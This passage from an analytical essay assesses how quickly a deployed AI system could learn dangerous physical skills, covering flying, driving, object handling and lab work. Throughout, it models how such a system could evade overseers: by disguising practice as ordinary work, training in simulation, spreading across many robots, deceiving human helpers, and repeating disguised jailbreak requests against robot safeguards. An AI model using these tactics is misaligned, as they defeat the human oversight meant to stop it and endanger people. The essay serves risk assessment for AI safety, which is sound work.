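Another objection is that nobody can model a superintelligence. Epoch AI replies that if a billion AI systems with the ability of top human experts could develop a technology within a few years, a billion smarter ones could too. The same reasoning puts an upper limit on the time needed to learn a physical skill. If eight ENPIRE stations learned to insert a pin in about 40 minutes, a better learner with the same equipment should not need longer.

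The physical steps set a lower limit on learning time. If even an ideal learner needed five rounds of one-minute trials, each depending on the last, it would take at least five minutes. For pin insertion, the gap between this limit and the measured upper limit would leave room for roughly an eightfold improvement. A skill that no robot has learned has no measured upper limit, so an estimate has to start from a similar skill or from the movements and measurements the new one requires.

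## How skilled a system must be to be dangerous

Useful work usually needs a high success rate, because someone has to correct every mistake or bear the loss. A system may be able to cause harm with a much lower success rate if it can keep trying until an attempt works. But if many steps have to work in a row, causing harm can take as much skill as the hardest useful work.

### One success in ten, or ten in a row

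Suppose that each attempt succeeds with chance p, and that the attempts are independent, so the result of one doesn't affect the next. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

because (1 − p)^k is the chance that all of them fail. If a task instead has k steps, and each must work the first time, the chance of completing it is

p^k

| Chance of success, p | At least one success in 10 attempts | All 10 steps succeed |
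|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97.2% | 0.0006% (1 in 169,000) |
| 0.95 | Over 99.99% | 59.9% |

Raising the chance of success on each attempt from 0.3 to 0.95 hardly helps a system that needs one success in ten attempts, but it makes a task in which ten steps must all succeed on the first attempt about 100,000 times more likely to succeed.

Causing harm is like making repeated attempts when failures have minor consequences, nobody reacts to them, and one success is enough. It is like the ten-step task when one mistake ruins everything, as in a long laboratory procedure. Most useful work is closer to the ten-step task, since a robot that packs ten items correctly only 60% of the time would annoy many customers. Epoch AI rates robots on a scale that runs from laboratory demonstrations to production, where they must prove economic value and meet their field's safety and quality standards. A system that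 only has to succeed once could be dangerous well before it reached the production level.

Being able to retry can greatly reduce the practice a harmful skill requires. The robots that Dong and colleagues brought to a 97% success rate already succeeded about 30% of the time or more when they began practising. For a task that allows ten independent attempts and needs only one success, 30% would have been good enough, because it gives about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once.

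Real attempts are often not independent. Suppose a robot always succeeds in 30% of rooms and always fails in the others, perhaps because its cameras don't work well in their lighting. Its average success rate is 30%, but ten attempts in the same room are no more likely to produce a success than one.

Retries can also make a long task much easier. If a robot with p = 0.3 can try each of the ten steps up to ten times, its chance of completing the whole task is (1 − 0.7¹⁰)¹⁰, or about 75%, usually in around 30 tries. Retries help only if a mistake leaves the robot able to try again. It usually can after dropping a tool, but it may have to start over after spoiling a sample.

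### Who pays for a failure

A careful operator compares what a success is worth with what a failure costs. If a success gains G and a failure costs C, an attempt is worthwhile on average only when pG is greater than (1 − p)C, which means that p must be above

p* = C / (G + C)

If the operator loses 19 times as much from a failure as they gain from a success, they should wait until the robot succeeds more than 95% of the time. When somebody else bears the loss, the operator loses almost nothing from a failure, so almost any chance of success is worth taking for them.

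The operator also has to consider rare accidents. If one movement in 1,000 injures someone, a robot that makes 1,000 movements has a 63% chance of causing at least one injury, so a robot with a good success rate may still be unfit to work near people. A system indifferent to injuries would not have this reason to wait until its accident rate was lower.

Indifference to damage doesn't make practice free, though. The system still needs working robots, and people may take away the ones it hasn't broken.

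### When being noticed restores the limit

Suppose that the owner notices each failure with chance d and then shuts the system down for good. If the system keeps trying until it either succeeds or loses access, its chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)d)

| Chance of success, p | Every failure noticed | Half noticed | One in ten noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | 46% | 81% |
| 0.01 | 1% | 2% | 9% |

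When the owner notices every failure, the system has only one chance, so it must be as reliable as a careful operator would want for a single attempt. It has to practise somewhere else first to become that reliable. The limit on learning speed applies fully to that practice, which also requires resets and repairs.

A system that practices where people can see it risks being stopped, even if no trial causes damage. If each trial has a 5% chance of making someone suspicious enough to stop the system, the system has a 60% chance of completing ten trials and a 0.6% chance of completing 100. A system that needs fewer trials to learn a skill is therefore also less likely to be stopped.

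Detection is much less useful if the practice looks like ordinary work. A warehouse robot gets better at gripping awkward objects by doing its job, and its owner probably welcomes the improvement. There may be no suspicious trial to detect, because the same grip serves harmless and harmful purposes. An overseer would have to test what the robot can now do, since it might have had very few accidents.

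Practice in simulation is even harder to detect. The only sign may be the use of computing power, which a robot company also uses for legitimate training. If the simulation differs greatly from the real world, the system would still need some real trials, which overseers could notice.

Stopping a system also requires stopping every robot that runs it. If the owner switches off one robot while a hundred others run the same policy, the system loses about 1% of its access.

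### Ways to avoid learning a motor skill

A system may not need to learn how to move something to get it moved. It could use a controller that someone else trained, a machine that already operates by itself, or a person.

Robots now commonly use existing controllers. Google DeepMind, as quoted by Human Progress, says its reasoning model Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 carries out tasks by calling other software, including vision-language-action models and functions written by users. The reasoning model selects the actions and checks whether they worked, while the other software produces the movements. When a system uses an existing controller, N for the motor skill is zero in the time formula, because somebody has already run the trials. The system still has to learn what the controller can do, which may take a few attempts.

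Self-driving cars and drones that follow a route offer a similar shortcut, because their makers have already solved the control problem. The remaining barrier is permission to give the machine instructions, so computer security and the machine's own refusals matter more than its learning speed.

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's latest vision-language-action model. The company also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a test it used to measure how well its robots resist disguised requests to do something dangerous. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports that Gemini 4 Argon, the language model that supervises the robot's decisions, resisted these requests 99.5% of the time, compared with 82% for an earlier model. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils new AI version for robots* gives lower figures, 98.8% and 73.5%.

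Both sets of figures show a large improvement, but repeated attempts matter here too. If each disguised request had an independent 0.5% chance of getting through, 100 requests would have a 39% chance of at least one success. At 1.2%, the chance would be 70%. The real chances may be lower, because a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones. A company that monitors refused requests can also cut off the sender long before the hundredth attempt. This is easier when the model runs on the company's own servers, as UA.News says Gemini Robotics 2.5 does.

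People are the most capable alternative to robots. A system could get them to do physical work by paying, persuading or deceiving them, and someone with the right training already has years of practice. But using people takes time, and they ask questions and can go to the police. If each of five helpers independently has a 10% chance of reporting the activity, there is a 41% chance that at least one will. Helpers who don't understand what they are part of are less likely to report it but also less able to correct mistakes.

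A deployed system doesn't have to learn a physical skill by trial and error if it can use a suitable controller, machine or person instead. The argument that the need for physical trials protects people from deployed systems therefore applies fully only when none of these is available.

### Four kinds of skill

The terms of the time formula differ a great deal between flying, driving, handling objects and laboratory work.

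| Skill | Trials needed (N) | Time per trial and reset (t + r) | Practice in parallel (m and u) | Damage (D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flying | Mostly simulated, few in the air | Seconds, with almost no reset while airborne | Easy with identical drones, apart from charging | A crash can destroy a drone, but small ones are cheap |
| Driving | Few for basic control, very many for rare events | Minutes, with long waits between rare events | Easy for a company with a large fleet | One crash can kill and may halt the fleet |
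| Handling objects | Roughly a hundred per task with human help | Seconds to minutes, often mostly reset | Easy if programs can reset the scene | Usually small |
| Laboratory work | Varies, with many steps that must all work | Often days before the result is clear | Limited by equipment, with long waits | Mostly lost materials and time |

### Flying

Flight is the physical skill in which machines have come closest to the best people, or passed them, with the least real practice. Swift, a University of Zurich racing drone whose results appeared in 2023, beat human champions, though Popular Science's *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record* notes that it did so in a controlled laboratory setting.

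An autonomous drone has since beaten human pilots on a competition track where the rules banned external positioning systems. *MonoRace* (2026) describes the drone, from Delft University of Technology, which raced in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 through 11 square gates with openings 1.5 metres wide. It won both the time trial and the knockout races against human pilots. According to Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, it completed two laps in 16.56 seconds with a single camera and reached about 102 kilometres an hour.

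Nearly all the trial and error took place in a simple, fast simulator. Guido de Croon, one of the researchers, told Live Science that the method needs "like millions of tries". The simulator didn't have to produce realistic pictures, because separate software turned the camera images into an estimate of the drone's position and speed, and the controller learned from such estimates.

Racing against other drones was harder, and the Delft drone came third of four AI drones because it had no way of avoiding collisions. ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026) reports that by January 2026 the Delft laboratory's team had won the multi-drone race at the next championship. The human world champion, MinChan Kim, still beat an AI drone, but only in the last race of a best-of-nine final. The organiser attributed the AI teams' progress almost entirely to better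 software, which is easier to copy than new hardware.

Racing is a task with many steps. A two-lap race has 22 gates in a row, so a drone that gets through each gate 95% of the time finishes only about a third of its races. At 99%, it finishes 80%. Flying slowly across an open field doesn't require passing through a series of narrow openings, and ordinary commercial drones already do it by themselves. The race results therefore overstate how much skill a drone needs for most purposes, including harmful ones.

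These racing controllers did not change during the race, but the drone in *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) kept learning while it flew. It started with a cautious policy that had taken only seconds to train on a simple model of the drone. Each round of learning then went as follows.

1. The drone flies its course and records how it actually moved.
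2. A network learns the difference between those movements and the simple model's predictions, which takes about three seconds.
3. The policy practises for about six seconds in the corrected model. Every simulated flight starts from a situation the real drone has just been in and looks only a short way ahead, so that errors don't build up.
4. If the drone is staying close enough to its planned path, the program gives it less time to complete the course. If the drone strays too far, the program gives it more.

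The drone's top speed on a straight back-and-forth course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres a second in about 100 seconds of flight. When Ren and colleagues added weight or clipped the propellers, the drone at first strayed from its path, but one round of learning removed much of the error. In another test, with a fan blowing across the route, two minutes of training cut the time for an inspection flight from 12 seconds to 7.

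The drone learned quickly because almost every term in the time formula was favourable. It needed no reset between laps, its position gave a continuous score instead of a pass or fail, and it kept flying while the computer updated the policy. It also increased its speed gradually, which made an early crash less likely.

But the drone depended on a motion-capture system, a set of cameras around the room that tracked its position 100 times a second. The learning ran on a desktop computer with a powerful graphics card. The drone also followed a fixed path with no obstacles. The Delft drone flew without outside tracking but did not learn in flight, so neither experiment shows that a drone on its own outdoors could do both. *On Your Own* (2025) lists reliably estimating position and speed during very fast flight as an open problem, which suggests that sensing may be a greater obstacle than the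 number of trials.

### Driving

Driving shows how large the gap between competence and acceptable risk can be. A teenager who learns to drive in 100 hours at an average of 25 miles an hour covers 2,500 miles. Showing by mileage alone that a driverless car causes no more deaths than human drivers takes about 275 million miles, or 110,000 times as far.

Even a very bad driver completes most trips. If a car were 1,000 times as likely as a human driver to have a fatal crash, it would have one about every 92,000 miles, based on the US rate that Kalra and Paddock used. It would therefore complete 99.99% of ten-mile trips without one. No taxi company could run such a car, but the risk would hardly limit what a system indifferent to deaths could do with it on a single trip.

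Such a system could also skip training for rare events, like a child running into the road. It would still have to learn enough to avoid being stopped, because people would soon notice a car that kept driving onto the pavement.

A deployed system is also unlikely to need to learn to drive, because companies have already built cars that drive themselves. The number of trials needed to learn would matter mainly for an unusual vehicle, such as a crane or a digger, if no suitable controller existed for it.

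### Handling objects

The best recent figure for handling objects in a working factory comes from a pilot of Gemini Robotics 2.5, in which a humanoid robot took metal brackets out of boxes of loose parts and put them on trays in the order each car needed. Infobae reports a 96% success rate on active production lines at Mercedes-Benz plants in Hungary and Germany. The chief executive of Apptronik, which makes the robot, said the models improved greatly in a few weeks of additional training and lost very little performance when moved to the factory.

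A 96% success rate may be too low for a factory. If the figure applies to each bracket, someone has to correct one in 25, and only about two thirds of ten-bracket trays would be right the first time. The robot noticed and filled some gaps by itself, and retries like this make long tasks practical. Kanishka Rao, a DeepMind director, said closing the remaining 4% would be difficult, according to UA.News. That 4% wouldn't matter for an aim that needed only one success in a few attempts.

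The 96% figure is for one task the robot was trained on, so it is weak evidence of how the same robot would handle an unfamiliar object. UA.News also reports that Carolina Parada, DeepMind's head of robotics, thinks developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different things. A dangerous skill that nobody had trained the robot for would depend on that broader ability, which is probably less reliable.

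A different body can be another obstacle. In July 2026, *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) called moving skills from one robot body to another "incredibly difficult". Yet the model it announced could adapt to a new machine in a few hours, according to The Next Web's *Google’s new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, which added that the model's robots were still slow and clumsy at the fiddliest tasks. A few hours is a short delay for a system with the owner's help, but a system without that help would first need access to the new machine and a way to train on it.

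### Laboratory work

Of the four, laboratory work is the least suited to fast learning, because many procedures work only if every step succeeds, and a mistake may not show for days.

An AI system could try to get people to do the physical work instead, and researchers have tested how much AI advice helps beginners. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 153 people with little laboratory experience were given a series of tasks chosen because of concerns about misuse. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks, with no human guidance and as many attempts as they liked. About half could use only the internet, and the others could also use leading language models from mid-2025.

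Four of the 77 people with AI help (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed the main sequence of tasks, a difference that was not statistically significant. A later analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI help made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62, so AI help may have had no benefit.

AI advice helped much more with biology questions on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that access to language models raised beginners' accuracy from about 5% to more than 17%. The two studies used different tasks and measures, so the comparison is only rough, but it fits the idea that a person can have the right instructions and still lack the practice to carry them out.

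The laboratory trial is good evidence about the models of mid-2025 but much weaker evidence about the far more capable models of late 2026. Only nine people finished the main sequence, so the trial could also have missed a moderate benefit. The participants were beginners who had 156 hours to learn manual skills that a trained technician already has. A system with a trained technician's help would therefore face a much smaller delay.
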